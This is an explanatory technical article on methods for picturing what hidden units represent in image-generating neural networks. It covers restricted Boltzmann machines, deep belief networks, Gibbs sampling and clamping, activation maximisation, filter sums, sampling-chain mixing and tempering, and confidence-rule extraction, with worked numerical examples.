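# Visualising what hidden units represent in image-generating neural networks

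## Image-generating networks and their hidden units

An image-generating neural network is a program that turns numbers into pictures. It starts from random noise, a class label or a written prompt and applies layers of simple arithmetic until the last layer holds a value for every pixel. The hidden units are the network's internal variables between the input and the last layer, and there can be thousands or millions of them. Nobody decides in advance what each one should represent. Training adjusts the connections between them until the network produces the right kind of images, and any meaning a unit has is a by-product. Researchers also call hidden units neurons or, in convolutional networks (which slide small filters across an image), channels. A variable that represents one pixel is a visible unit.

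Image-generating networks output pictures, so researchers have tried to make a picture for each hidden unit too, hoping to see what the unit represents. Several methods exist, and they can give different pictures for the same unit. Understanding why requires knowing how the networks work.

Much of the early research used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all, with grey levels from 0 to 255. In *Deep Logic Networks*, Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2018) rescale these levels to lie between 0 and 1. Some researchers round every pixel to fully on or fully off, while others keep the grey levels and treat each one as the probability that the pixel is on. Treating grey levels as probabilities works for ink on a blank background but not for photographs, where mid-grey is an actual shade.

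### Why first-layer weights make pictures

A unit in the first hidden layer multiplies each pixel's value by the weight of its connection to that pixel, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1. In an MNIST network where every unit connects to every pixel, each unit has 784 weights. Placing each weight at its pixel's position, with positive weights in white, negative ones in black and zero in grey, gives a 28 by 28 image. Ink in the white regions moves the unit's value towards 1, and ink in the black regions moves it towards 0.

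In *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2010) recommends this display for checking a network during training and calls the pictures "receptive fields". He warns against using a different brightness scale for each unit. If every picture is stretched to full contrast, a unit with almost no weight anywhere looks as definite as a strong one.

The pictures are often easy to interpret. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, describe the usual result as stroke detectors for digits and edge detectors for patches of natural images. Cocco, Monasson and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 400 hidden units on MNIST and also found strokes. Only about a tenth of the weights differed from zero. A typical digit strongly activated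 around 20 units, so each digit is roughly a combination of 20 pieces that can each be pictured.

Displaying a unit's weights as an image is less useful in the second layer, where units have no direct connections to pixels. If the first hidden layer has 500 units, a second-layer unit has 500 weights, one for each of them, with no natural arrangement on a page. Reordering the first-layer units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. The 500 weights can still be displayed as a strip of grey squares, but the pattern depends on the arbitrary numbering of the units. Deeper filters in a convolutional network keep a small spatial grid, but the grid spans the channels of the layer below instead of pixels. The slides for Georgia Tech's *CS 4803 / 7643*, a deep learning course, note that these filters can be displayed but are "not that interesting".

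Replacing each of the 500 weights with the picture of the unit it leads to, then adding up the pictures, only approximates what the unit computes, because the squashing step sits between the layers. For anything past the first layer, a researcher has to run the network, and the choice of how to run it starts to matter.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is about the simplest image generator with hidden units. It has a visible layer and a hidden layer, and every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Each visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer don't connect to each other, which is why the machine is called "restricted". The connections are symmetric, so each one has the same weight in both directions.

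Everything about an RBM follows from its energy function, a formula that scores any combination of pixels x and hidden units h. Tran (2016), in *Representation decomposition for knowledge extraction and sharing using restricted Boltzmann machines*, writes it in this form:

E(x,h) = −Σ x_i w_ij h_j − Σ a_i x_i − Σ b_j h_j

Here x_i is pixel i, h_j is hidden unit j, w_ij is the weight between them, and a_i and b_j are their biases. The first sum runs over all pairs of a pixel and a hidden unit, and a pair counts only when both are on. Low energy means high probability:

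p(x,h) = exp(−E(x,h)) / Z

A positive weight lowers the energy when the two units it connects are both on, which makes that combination more likely, and a negative weight does the reverse. Each unit's bias sets how readily it turns on without input from other units.

Z is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible combination of pixel and hidden-unit values, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, there are 2 to the power 1,284 combinations, which is too many to add up directly. Fischer and Igel note in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that even with the available shortcuts, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the smaller layer.

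One can calculate, without knowing Z, how likely each hidden unit is to be on given an image, and how likely each pixel is to be on given the hidden units.

P(h_j = 1 | x) = σ(Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j)

P(x_i = 1 | h) = σ(Σ_j w_ij h_j + a_i)

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the squashing step from earlier. It gives 0.5 at t = 0, about 0.88 at t = 2 and about 0.02 at t = −4. The second formula comes from comparing two combinations that differ only in whether pixel i is on. Turning the pixel on lowers the energy by t = Σ_j w_ij h_j + a_i, which makes the combination e^t times as probable, since Z cancels in the ratio. With everything else fixed, the probabilities of on and off add to 1 and have ratio e^t, so they must be σ(t) and 1 − σ(t). The first formula follows in the same way.

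One more formula helps with the question of what a single unit contributes. Add up the probabilities over all settings of the hidden units, and what remains is the probability of an image:

p(x) = (1/Z) · Π_i exp(a_i x_i) · Π_j (1 + exp(b_j + Σ_i w_ij x_i))

Each hidden unit supplies one factor in the second product, and that factor is large for images that match the unit's weights. An image is probable when the product of the factors is large. No hidden unit produces a digit by itself, and a unit may well only correct what other units would otherwise produce.

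To train the network, Hinton measures how often each pixel and hidden unit are on together, both when training images drive the network and when it runs freely, and changes the weight between them in proportion to the difference. This rule does not reward a unit for representing something a person could name. Averaging over free runs takes a lot of computation, so in practice researchers start from a training image and run the network for only one or a few steps, a shortcut called contrastive divergence.

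### Gibbs sampling

Sampling an image from an RBM means sampling from p(x,h) without knowing Z. The standard method is Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly samples new values for some of the variables given the current values of the rest. This is convenient in an RBM because units in the same layer don't affect each other directly, so the method can update a whole layer at once.

The process starts with any image, even random specks. In each round, the network computes the probability that each hidden unit is on, then turns each unit on or off at random according to that probability. From the resulting hidden states, it computes the probability that each pixel is on and sets the pixels at random in the same way. Cocco and colleagues describe the first step as extracting features from the image and the second as reconstructing an image from those features, both with some randomness.

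After enough rounds, the starting point no longer affects the result, and each image appears with the probability the energy function assigns to it. Fischer and Igel give the proof, which relies on σ never reaching exactly 0 or 1, so any combination of unit values can eventually lead to any other.

Large weights push the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so each random choice is nearly certain and the chain of images changes very slowly. It might produce only one style of the digit 4 in its entire run. Any picture of a hidden unit that relies on sampling has this weakness, so a sharp, consistent set of samples could mean either that the unit is specific or that the chain got stuck.

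Gibbs sampling also allows clamping, which means holding a unit at a chosen value while the rest continue to change. With the label for "7" clamped on, the network produces images of sevens. The same method works on a hidden unit.

### Stacking and the downward pass

A single RBM has one layer of features. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, showed how to stack RBMs into a deeper generator called a deep belief network (DBN). The method trains an RBM on the images, freezes its weights, then runs every training image through it and records the hidden units' activities. These activities become the training data for a second RBM, whose visible units are the first one's hidden units. The same procedure can be repeated to add more layers.

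Under ideal training, each new layer is guaranteed to improve a lower bound on the probability that the network gives to the data. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee does not hold with contrastive divergence, but the method still worked well. Their MNIST network had 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, ten label units at the top, and about 1.7 million weights. After further fine-tuning, it misclassified 1.25% of the test digits, compared with 1.4% for the best comparable support vector machine, a leading method at the time.

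In the finished stack, only the top two layers keep their two-way connections. Below them, generation runs only downward. To make an image, one first runs Gibbs sampling in the top two layers, then makes a single downward pass. Each step of the pass computes the probabilities for the next layer down from the states of the layer above, then samples that layer's states, ending with the pixels. Every step uses the formula for P(x_i = 1 | h), with the lower layer in place of the pixels.

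The last step in generating an image usually leaves out the random sampling of pixels. In the animations described in the University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies*, each frame shows the probability that each pixel is on, so grey regions are those where pixels could be either on or off. The animations run for 300 rounds from a random start, with a downward pass every three rounds. According to the page, 300 rounds isn't always enough for the network to settle on the right digit.

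A downward pass can also start from one hidden unit. Tran sets that unit to 1 and every other unit in its layer to 0, then computes downwards to the pixels. On a three-layer DBN trained on MNIST, this produced curves for the first hidden layer, larger shapes for the second, and what looked like whole digits for the third. For a first-layer unit, the pass computes σ(a_i + w_ij) for each pixel, which is the weight image with the pixel biases added and the sigmoid applied. For units in higher layers, it shows what the weights alone could not.

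### GANs, latent diffusion models and sparse autoencoders

RBMs and DBNs have the advantage that one can write down what every unit does. Later generators make far better images, but their hidden units are harder to describe.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator to improve. The hidden units of interest are in the generator's layers. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) treat each channel as one unit. Each channel is a grid of values, usually coarser than the image, so one can enlarge the grid, lay it over the image and check whether the unit is active where, say, the trees are. One can also set the channel to zero and see whether the trees disappear. Information about trees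 must be somewhere in the layer, since the rest of the generator makes the image from that layer alone. Bau and colleagues wanted to find out whether a few units carry this information separately from the others.

A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, does most of its computation on a compressed code for the image instead of on pixels. The code starts as pure noise. A denoising network repeatedly estimates the noise and removes part of it, often over dozens of steps and usually guided by a text prompt. A decoder then turns the cleaned code into pixels. Most of the hidden units that researchers study are in the denoising network. Because this network runs again at every step, each activation is tied to a step as well as a position in the image, and the same unit can be active early on and inactive later. As with a GAN, researchers can record these activations, or overwrite them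 and compare the resulting images.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) isn't an image generator. It is a tool for taking apart the hidden layers of one. An autoencoder in general has an encoder, which turns an input into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into something close to the input. With more code units than inputs it could simply copy everything across, and Erhan and colleagues mention forcing most of the code to stay at zero as one way to prevent that. An SAE applies this idea to the activations of a chosen layer, and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

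activation ≈ baseline + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Each d is a direction, each f is the amount of that direction present, and nearly all the f values are zero at any one time. A direction together with its value is an SAE feature. Researchers use SAEs because single units are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, in the hope that features will be less so. The features belong to the SAE, which is separate from the generator. One can measure a feature's value at each position and step, or add its direction to the generator's activations and see what changes.

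### What turns a unit on, and what it adds

What a unit represents can mean either which inputs activate it or what it adds to the output when active. These two meanings tend to get confused in pictures of units, because both are shown as images.

For an RBM the difference has an exact form. The first question concerns p(h_j = 1 | x), the chance that the unit is on given an image. The second concerns p(x | h_j = 1), the chance of an image given that the unit is on. Erhan and colleagues connect them with Bayes' rule:

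p(h_j = 1 | x) = p(x | h_j = 1) · p(h_j = 1) / p(x)

The term p(h_j = 1) is the same for every image, so the two rankings of images differ only through the division by p(x), which favours images the network rarely produces.

For example, an RBM might have two pixels and one hidden unit. Pixel A is in a corner where ink almost never falls, and has a bias of −8. (Hinton's guide suggests starting each pixel's bias at the logarithm of its odds of being on, which is about −8 for a pixel with ink in one image out of 3,000.) Pixel B is nearer the middle and has a bias of −1. The hidden unit has a bias of −3, with a weight of 4 to A and 2 to B. There are four possible images, and the numbers for each can be calculated from the formulas above.

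| Image | Chance that the unit is on, given the image | Chance of the image, given that the unit is on |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 4.7% | 26.4% |
| A only | 73.1% | 0.5% |
| B only | 26.9% | 71.8% |
| A and B | 95.3% | 1.3% |

The image that activates the unit most strongly has both pixels, A and B, inked. A alone activates it much more than B alone, so one would probably call the unit a corner detector. But judged by the images sampled while the unit is held on, it draws B. Nearly three quarters of those images show B and nothing else. Turning the unit on raises the chance of ink at B from 27% to 73%, and at A from 0.03% to 1.8%.

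Both answers are correct. The weight to A is twice the weight to B, as a weight picture would show, but the bias on A is so strongly negative that an input of 4 barely affects it. The network on its own would produce the image with both pixels only about once in 600 draws, yet a search for the strongest response would show that image.

This unit is an easy case because it has the same weights in both directions. When Hinton and colleagues fine-tune their DBN, they let the upward and downward weights of the lower layers drift apart, so one set of weights determines what turns a unit on and another determines what it draws. A GAN's generator doesn't take an image as input, so the closest equivalent to asking what turns a unit on is asking which generated images it is active in. Bau and colleagues caution that a unit can track an object closely without causing it. For example, a unit that is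 active wherever there are trees might be helping to draw the sky behind them.

A unit's effect on a pixel also depends on the activity of the other units. If other hidden units had already brought the total at pixel B to 6, the chance of ink there would be 99.8%, and a further push of 2 from the invented unit would raise it to 99.97%, an invisible change. With the others off, the same push would change the pixel from usually blank to usually inked. Tran's pictures were made with the other units in the layer set to zero, a state that the network might never reach while generating a digit.

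## Sampling, optimisation and weighted filters in a deep belief network

Researchers used sampling to picture digits before they used it to picture hidden units. Hinton, Osindero and Teh trained the top layer of their deep belief network (DBN) with the correct labels as part of the input, using ten label units, of which exactly one is on at a time. To picture a class of digit, they clamped its label and ran 1,000 rounds of Gibbs sampling between images. They also displayed runs that started from random specks with the label clamped, making a downward pass every 20 rounds.

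In a section titled "Looking into the Mind of a Neural Network", they described what such an image means. In their view, a pattern of activity in the top layers represents a hypothetical outside world in which that pattern would be an accurate perception. The downward pass produces a picture of that world.

This works well for a label unit because the training data tie it to one digit. With a hidden unit, the viewer has to infer what the unit represents from the picture. In June 2009, Erhan and colleagues clamped hidden units and compared the results with two other methods on the same network.

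### Clamping one hidden unit

Suppose the unit is number i in layer j. Layers j − 1 and j form an RBM, because a DBN grows one RBM at a time. The sampling method goes like this:

1. Start the chain from random values, with unit i set to 1.
2. Sample layer j − 1 given layer j.
3. Sample layer j given layer j − 1, except for unit i, which stays at 1.
4. After 100 rounds of steps 2 and 3, pass down from layer j − 1 to the pixels and keep the image.
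5. Continue the chain for another 100 rounds to get the next image.

One can then display the samples in a row or average them into a single picture. The number of samples is almost the only thing to tune. But the method needs a network that can generate samples, so Erhan and colleagues could not use it on a DBN fine-tuned as a classifier or on a stack of autoencoders.

The layers above j are not used. In a complete three-layer DBN, the third layer influences which second-layer units are active together, so the same second-layer unit might contribute to somewhat different images than it does without the third layer.

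For a single RBM, the energy function gives the exact effect of clamping a hidden unit. Setting h_j to 1 turns the terms −x_i w_ij h_j into −x_i w_ij, which have the same form as the pixel-bias terms −a_i x_i. Clamping the unit is therefore the same as removing it from the RBM and adding its weight image to the pixel biases, which become a_i + w_ij. The other hidden units still fill in the rest of the digit during sampling.

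This is where the method differs from Tran's, which keeps the rest of the layer at 0. If r stands for a setting of all the other units in the layer, clamping gives

p(x | h_i = 1) = Σ_r p(x | h_i = 1, r) · p(r | h_i = 1)

which is an average over everything the other units might be doing, weighted by how often they do it. Tran's picture uses the single term in which r is all zeros.

The two methods can give very different results. For example, a pixel might have a bias of −4 and a weight of 3 to each of two hidden units, the second of which has a bias of 0. With the first unit on and the second off, the chance of ink is σ(−1), or 27%. If the first unit is clamped on and the second is free to change, ink and the second unit make each other more likely. The second unit is then on 86% of the time, and the chance of ink is about 80%.

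A third choice is to hold the other units at their average values. *Variational Autoencoders for Feature Detection of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data* (2016) does this for a variational autoencoder, a generator whose hidden variables take continuous values. Averaging properly over the other variables would need about 100,000 samples on MNIST, and would give the picture for only one value of the chosen variable. The paper's shortcut is to raise the chosen variable above its mean, leave the others at theirs, and subtract the image produced with every variable at its mean. Subtraction would also help with clamped units, because the mean of clamped samples contains whatever digits have in common, such as ink in the middle and blank corners. Subtracting the mean of unclamped samples would show what goes with the unit in particular.

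### Searching for the strongest input

Sampling shows what the network generates when a unit is on. To find out what turns the unit on, one could run a dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activation. Erhan and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how many images to keep or how to combine them, and that only a small part of each image may matter, which is hard to tell by looking.

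They searched over all possible images instead, a method they call activation maximisation:

x* = the x with ‖x‖ = ρ that makes h_ij(x) largest

Here h_ij(x) is the total input to unit i of layer j, including its bias, before the squashing step, and ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The norm has to stay fixed because otherwise h_ij(x) may have no largest value. If a first-layer unit responds positively to some image, making the image brighter would always increase the response.

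Among images of a fixed norm, the sum Σ w_i x_i is largest when the image is proportional to the weights, so the optimal input for a first-layer unit is its weight image. Activation maximisation therefore extends the weight image to layers that have no direct connection to the pixels.

Higher layers have no such formula, so the search uses gradient ascent. Each pixel starts at a random value between 0 and 1. The computer calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the activation most, and rescales the image to the average norm of the dataset. It repeats these steps until the activation hardly rises. The search can end on a local optimum, where no small change helps but a different image would activate the unit more. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the search from nine random starts for each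 unit and kept the best result.

Pixel values could leave the range from 0 to 1 during optimisation, because keeping them inside it made the pictures worse. An optimised image can therefore contain negative values. It is closer to a filter than to a digit, and we shouldn't expect the network to generate anything like it.

Activation maximisation needs only gradients, which any network trained in the usual way provides. It has therefore stayed in use longer than the DBN, and researchers now apply versions of it to diffusion models.

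### Adding up filters

In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) used the simplest of the three methods, which doesn't require running the network. They pictured each second-layer unit as the sum of the first-layer weight images, each multiplied by the weight connecting it to that unit.

Their network suited this treatment. They trained two layers on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 14 by 14 pixels, with a penalty that kept every hidden unit off most of the time. The first layer learned short oriented edges. Most second-layer weights were very small, but a few were strongly positive or negative, so three or four edges accounted for most of each picture. Some second-layer units combined edges along one line into a contour, and others combined edges that meet at a corner or junction.

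Lee and colleagues also tested the units with stimuli, which most work of this period did not do. They fed the network images of two lines meeting at various angles and recorded which angle activated each second-layer unit most. For 17% of the units, the preferred angle was between 60 and 120 degrees. An earlier study of macaque monkeys found the same preference in 22% of neurons in V2, an area of the visual cortex. In an ordinary DBN without the penalty, only 2% of units had it. Units in the network did respond to corners, so the corner pictures were not just an artefact of adding up filters.

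Without the penalty, many more first-layer units have non-negligible weights. Erhan and colleagues had no automatic way to choose how many of the most strongly connected filters to keep for each unit, so they settled on 100 by eye. They warn that keeping very few can give a misleading picture.

### How the methods are related

The three methods look unrelated, but under certain conditions they must agree.

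Bayes' rule, p(on | x) = p(x | on) · p(on) / p(x), connects sampling with optimisation. Activation maximisation looks for the x that maximises p(on | x), since the squashing function always increases with the activation. Sampling draws images from p(x | on). Suppose, as an extreme case, that every image sampled with the unit on is the same image, x⁺, so the mean of the samples is x⁺ too. For any other image p(x | on) is zero, so by Bayes' rule p(on | x) is also zero, and activation maximisation must also return x⁺.

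Strictly this can't happen in an RBM, because σ never reaches 0 and every image keeps some probability. Erhan and colleagues state a weaker version: the pictures should be very similar if p(x | on) concentrates enough around x⁺ compared with p(x). How much is enough follows from Bayes' rule. For x⁺ to beat another image x in the search, we need

p(x⁺ | on) / p(x | on) > p(x⁺) / p(x)

That is, x⁺ must outnumber x by more when the unit is on than it does in general.

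The two-pixel network in the previous section fails this test. The image with only pixel B inked is about 55 times as common as the image with both pixels inked when the hidden unit is on, but about 193 times as common among all the images the network generates. The unit makes B alone less dominant, which is why the search and the samples gave different results.

In practice, nobody can also compute p(on | x) exactly for units above the first layer, so the search uses the activation from a single upward pass instead. The search also covers images with impossible pixel values, to which the network assigns no probability. The derivation explains why the methods might agree, but whether they do in a real network still needs to be checked.

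The link between optimisation and adding up filters comes from the gradient. Ignoring biases, a second-layer unit's activation is Σ_k v_k σ(w_k · x), where w_k holds the weights of first-layer unit k and v_k is that unit's connection to the second-layer unit. Differentiating with respect to the pixels gives

gradient = Σ_k v_k s_k (1 − s_k) w_k, where s_k = σ(w_k · x)

This is a weighted sum of filters with one extra factor, s_k(1 − s_k). The factor is 0.25 for a first-layer unit at 0.5, about 0.1 for a unit at 0.88, and about 0.01 for a unit at 0.99. If all the first-layer units are near 0.5, they share the same factor, and the gradient points in the direction of the filter sum, Σ_k v_k w_k. Keeping only the largest v_k gives the picture Lee and colleagues made.

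So the filter sum is roughly the first step of a gradient ascent that starts where no first-layer unit is firmly on or off. Activation maximisation takes further steps, and as the image changes, some first-layer units approach 0 or 1 and stop contributing much to the gradient, while others contribute more. The two pictures should have parts in common, but the optimised one should be sharper.

### Results for digits and image patches

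Erhan and colleagues used two datasets. One was an enlarged MNIST with 2.5 million training images, made by stretching and bending the original digits at random. The other had 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. They trained a DBN with three hidden layers on each dataset, and also a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose layers learn to restore an input after random corruption. They compared all three methods on the second layer of the DBN.

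When a unit was clamped, the samples looked like real digits. A typical unit produced one or two kinds of image, and the mean of its samples looked like a digit or two superimposed digits. For natural image patches, each unit's samples all showed roughly the same pattern.

The optimised images looked more like parts of digits, although some third-layer units produced what Erhan and colleagues call "pseudo-digits". The filter sums seemed to contain only pieces of the optimised images. For many units, all three kinds of picture shared features, and the researchers considered the optimised ones the sharpest and most interesting.

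Erhan and colleagues suggest that the digit parts found by optimisation may describe what a unit does more accurately than the sampled digits, because other units contribute to every sample. In an RBM they must contribute to some extent, since clamping one unit leaves all the others running. But "what a unit does" here means what it detects. Neither a sampled digit nor a digit part with negative ink in it shows how the generated image changes when the unit comes on. Erhan and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary. Optimisation gives a feature, and people must think of images that fit it, while sampling gives images from which people must work out the common feature.

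The consistency of the optimisation surprised them most. A third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of 784 pixels and could easily have many local optima, yet most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern, with nearly equal activations. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these units have one dominant preferred input.

Nine starting images is a small sample, and they were more alike than "random" suggests. When every pixel is a random number between 0 and 1, any two images share a large grey component, so their directions in pixel space are only about 41 degrees apart, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions. The result is good evidence that the search doesn't depend on small details of the noise, but weaker evidence that no second pattern exists. Starting from real digits of different classes would have been a harder test.

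A unit's preferred pattern could also be clear but excite half the layer. To check for this, Erhan and colleagues fed each unit's optimal pattern back into the network and recorded how the other units responded. They arranged the results in a grid, with patterns as rows and units as columns. The strongest values lay on the diagonal, which holds each unit's response to its own pattern, so the patterns were mostly specific. However, they had first normalised the grid to remove the effect of units that respond to very many patterns. This makes the diagonal easier to see, but it also plays down the units for which a single picture would be most misleading. The inputs were also all optimised images, so the check doesn't show how selective the units are on ordinary digits.

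On natural image patches, the DBN's first-layer filters lacked the clean, localised edges that the autoencoder learned, but activation maximisation showed that the DBN's second-layer units responded to edges and gratings. Anyone who looked only at the first layer would probably have dismissed the network.

The methods failed on slightly larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels. Optimisation reached different optima from different starting points, and clamping a unit produced many kinds of image, whose mean was no longer interpretable. Erhan and colleagues attribute this to the images' complexity rather than their size, which seems right, since MNIST digits are larger (784 pixels, compared with 400). Digits are simpler than natural images, and the earlier result of one pattern per unit may have depended on that.

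*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) later reported similar evidence from a deep network that classifies photographs. For each hidden unit, it takes the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activate the unit most and uses them to produce several optimised pictures instead of one. Units in every layer gave recognisably different pictures, or facets, and some units in the sixth and seventh layers seemed to blend different objects. For a unit like that, keeping only the best of nine runs would hide most of what it responds to.

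There was also no objective way to say which method was best. Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the pictures by eye. Sharpness is a poor guide, because a sharp picture could have little to do with how the unit behaves in the network. Erhan and colleagues did not test this connection by switching a unit off, or by using its picture to predict its response to new digits and then measuring that response.

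### Why the sampling chain gets stuck

Samples may all look alike only because the chain got stuck. A chain mixes well if it moves freely among all the kinds of image to which the network assigns high probability.

Even a tiny RBM can produce a chain that mixes badly. One example has ten pixels and one hidden unit, with the same weight w on every connection, a bias of −w/2 on each pixel and a bias of −5w on the hidden unit. By symmetry, the network gives equal probability to mostly inked and mostly blank images. Gibbs sampling can move from one kind to the other only when about half the pixels take their less likely value, given the hidden unit's state, in the same round. The rate at which this happens can be calculated exactly.

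| Weight w | Chance of ink when the unit is on | Average wait for the unit to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 11 rounds |
| 4 | 88% | 420 rounds |
| 6 | 95% | 36,000 rounds |

The images at w = 6 are only a little cleaner than those at w = 4, but the wait is more than 80 times as long. Someone who took a sample every 100 rounds at w = 6 would probably see hundreds of inked images in a row and conclude that the network generates nothing else.

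The same thing happens in large networks as training improves them. An untrained network spreads its probability widely, so a chain can move anywhere. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) describes how training sharpens the probable regions until wide, nearly empty gaps separate them, while Gibbs sampling still moves in small steps. According to *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024), mixing time also peaks sharply whenever the network learns a new kind of image during training.

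Clamping a unit does not avoid this, because the remaining units still form an RBM. If the clamped unit contributes to both 4s and 9s, many other units have to change together before the chain can move from a 4 to a 9.

Gibbs chains tend to mix better in deeper layers. *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues, 2012) explains why using photographic negatives. Suppose a dataset contains images and their negatives. In pixel space, moving from an image to its negative requires flipping nearly every pixel at once, which a Gibbs chain will almost never do. If a higher layer has one unit for "negative", the chain can make the same move by flipping that unit alone. In the paper's MNIST experiment, a chain in the first layer stayed on essentially the same digit for all 25 samples in a sequence, while a chain in the second layer moved among the classes.

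This makes the samples of Erhan and colleagues more believable, because they clamped second-layer units and so ran their chains between the first and second hidden layers, not between the first layer and the pixels. Still, they acknowledge that the chain doesn't always mix well, and they took an image every 100 rounds, whereas Hinton and colleagues waited 1,000. When a digit unit gives "one or two" kinds of image, the true number could be higher. Comparing several chains from different starts would help to find out.

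Little of the theory on when mixing is fast applies to trained image networks. Feng, Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines*, prove that the number of steps needed for mixing grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of units, provided that every nonzero weight is above some positive constant and no bias is negative. For networks with negative weights beyond a certain threshold, the number of steps grows exponentially, and sampling by any method is NP-hard, so most computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm to exist. An RBM trained on digits usually has weights of both signs and negative biases on the many pixels that are nearly always blank, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The ten-pixel network above has only positive weights, but its negative biases put it outside the theorem.

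The usual remedy is tempering. Parallel tempering runs several copies of the network at once, each with its energy multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. A small multiplier makes the probabilities of different images more similar, so that copy moves easily between images but generates poor ones. Occasionally the algorithm proposes to swap the states of two neighbouring copies, and accepts or rejects the swap by a rule that keeps the original network's probabilities correct. These swaps let the original chain jump to a distant image that it would hardly ever reach alone.

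Parallel tempering takes a lot of copies. In *Deep Tempering*, Desjardins, Luo and colleagues (2014) replaced the flattened copies with the upper layers of a DBN, which already mix well, and swapped states between one layer's hidden units and the visible units of the RBM above. They tested this on an artificial dataset built from five random-noise images, which is hard to sample because some of the five form narrow, isolated peaks in the distribution. A single RBM trained with ordinary Gibbs sampling reached a log-likelihood of −329.6 on test images (higher is better). Adding one layer for swapping raised this to −120.4. Parallel tempering with about 50 chains had earlier reached around −175. Another tempering method reached −110.5, but it used 505 chains, compared with ten for deep tempering.

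That work aimed to improve training, but the same swaps would work with a unit clamped in the bottom RBM, as long as the algorithm rejects any swap that would turn the unit off. Mixing is still an open problem. *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026) notes that in parallel and deep tempering a state can move only between neighbouring distributions, and aims to allow longer jumps. Another option is to extract logical rules from the weights, which avoids sampling altogether.

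### Sampling a neuron without a chain

One can also design a network so that sampling needs no Markov chain. Sharir, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Tensorial Mixture Models*, built a convolutional network that is also a tree of hidden random variables. The top variable covers the whole image, its children cover quarters of it, and so on down to small patches that don't overlap. Each patch comes from one of 32 simple distributions, and the variables above it determine which one.

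A neuron in this network is one possible value of one of these variables. If a layer has 256 channels, then the variable at each position in it can take 256 values, with one neuron for each. The weights leading down from a neuron are all non-negative and add up to 1, so they can serve directly as probabilities:

P(child takes value i | parent takes value c) = w_i^(c)

To picture neuron c, one fixes its variable at c, draws a value for each child from these probabilities, then for each grandchild, and so on down to the pixels. Each sweep starts afresh and gives one sample, so there is no Markov chain that needs time to converge or could get stuck. Similar samples therefore mean that the neuron represents similar patches.

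The tree structure also mostly removes the need to choose, as one must in a DBN, between averaging over the other units in the layer and setting them to zero. A variable can take only one value at a time, as with the digit labels, so fixing one neuron rules out its alternatives. Once that value is fixed, the part of the image below it doesn't depend on anything elsewhere in the tree.

Sharir and colleagues displayed samples for neurons in the top three layers on MNIST. The top layer has a single variable with 512 values, the next has a 2 by 2 grid of variables with 256 values each, and the one below that has a 4 by 4 grid with 128 values each. Small strokes combine into larger pieces and then into whole digits as the layers get higher.

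These clean pictures depend on restrictions in the tree's design. Each neuron can only choose among the patterns below it, within its own square of the image. In an RBM, all the hidden units act on the same pixels at once, and a unit with negative weights can remove ink that other units would have put there. Most image generators also lack these restrictions, and in a GAN or a diffusion model many units contribute to every pixel.

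## Extracting logical rules from hidden units

An RBM's weights and biases fully determine its behaviour, so one can try to describe a hidden unit without generating any images. Tran and d'Avila Garcez turn each unit's weights into a line of logic called a confidence rule, such as

1.5 : h ↔ x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ x3

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ↔ means "if and only if". Each x stands for a pixel and is true when the pixel is on. The rule equates hidden unit h with a pattern in which pixels 1 and 3 are on and pixel 2 is off. A pixel or its negation is called a literal, and literals joined by ∧ form a conjunction. The number in front is the confidence value, which can be any non-negative number and is not a probability.

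Tran gives the example of a white plus sign on a 3-by-3 pixel grid. With the pixels numbered row by row, the formula for the pattern is ¬x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3 ∧ x4 ∧ x5 ∧ x6 ∧ ¬x7 ∧ x8 ∧ ¬x9. With nine pixels, a person can easily turn the formula back into the picture.

### From penalty logic to confidence rules

The idea of attaching numbers to logical formulas comes from penalty logic, which Gadi Pinkas developed in the 1990s for networks with symmetric connections. Each formula has a penalty, and a combination of true and false values incurs the penalty of every formula it violates. The preferred combination is the one with the lowest total penalty. As Tran explains, Pinkas proved that finding this combination is equivalent to minimising a network's energy. One can convert a set of penalty formulas into a network whose lowest energy, over all settings of the hidden units, equals the total penalty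 plus a constant.

A network is easy to convert into logical formulas when its visible units connect directly to each other. An energy term of −5xy lowers the energy by 5 when x and y are both on, so it becomes the formula x ∧ y, with a penalty of 5 for violating it. But in an RBM, every connection joins a pixel to a hidden unit. Converting each connection this way gives thousands of formulas like "pixel 12 and hidden unit 40", which only restate the weights.

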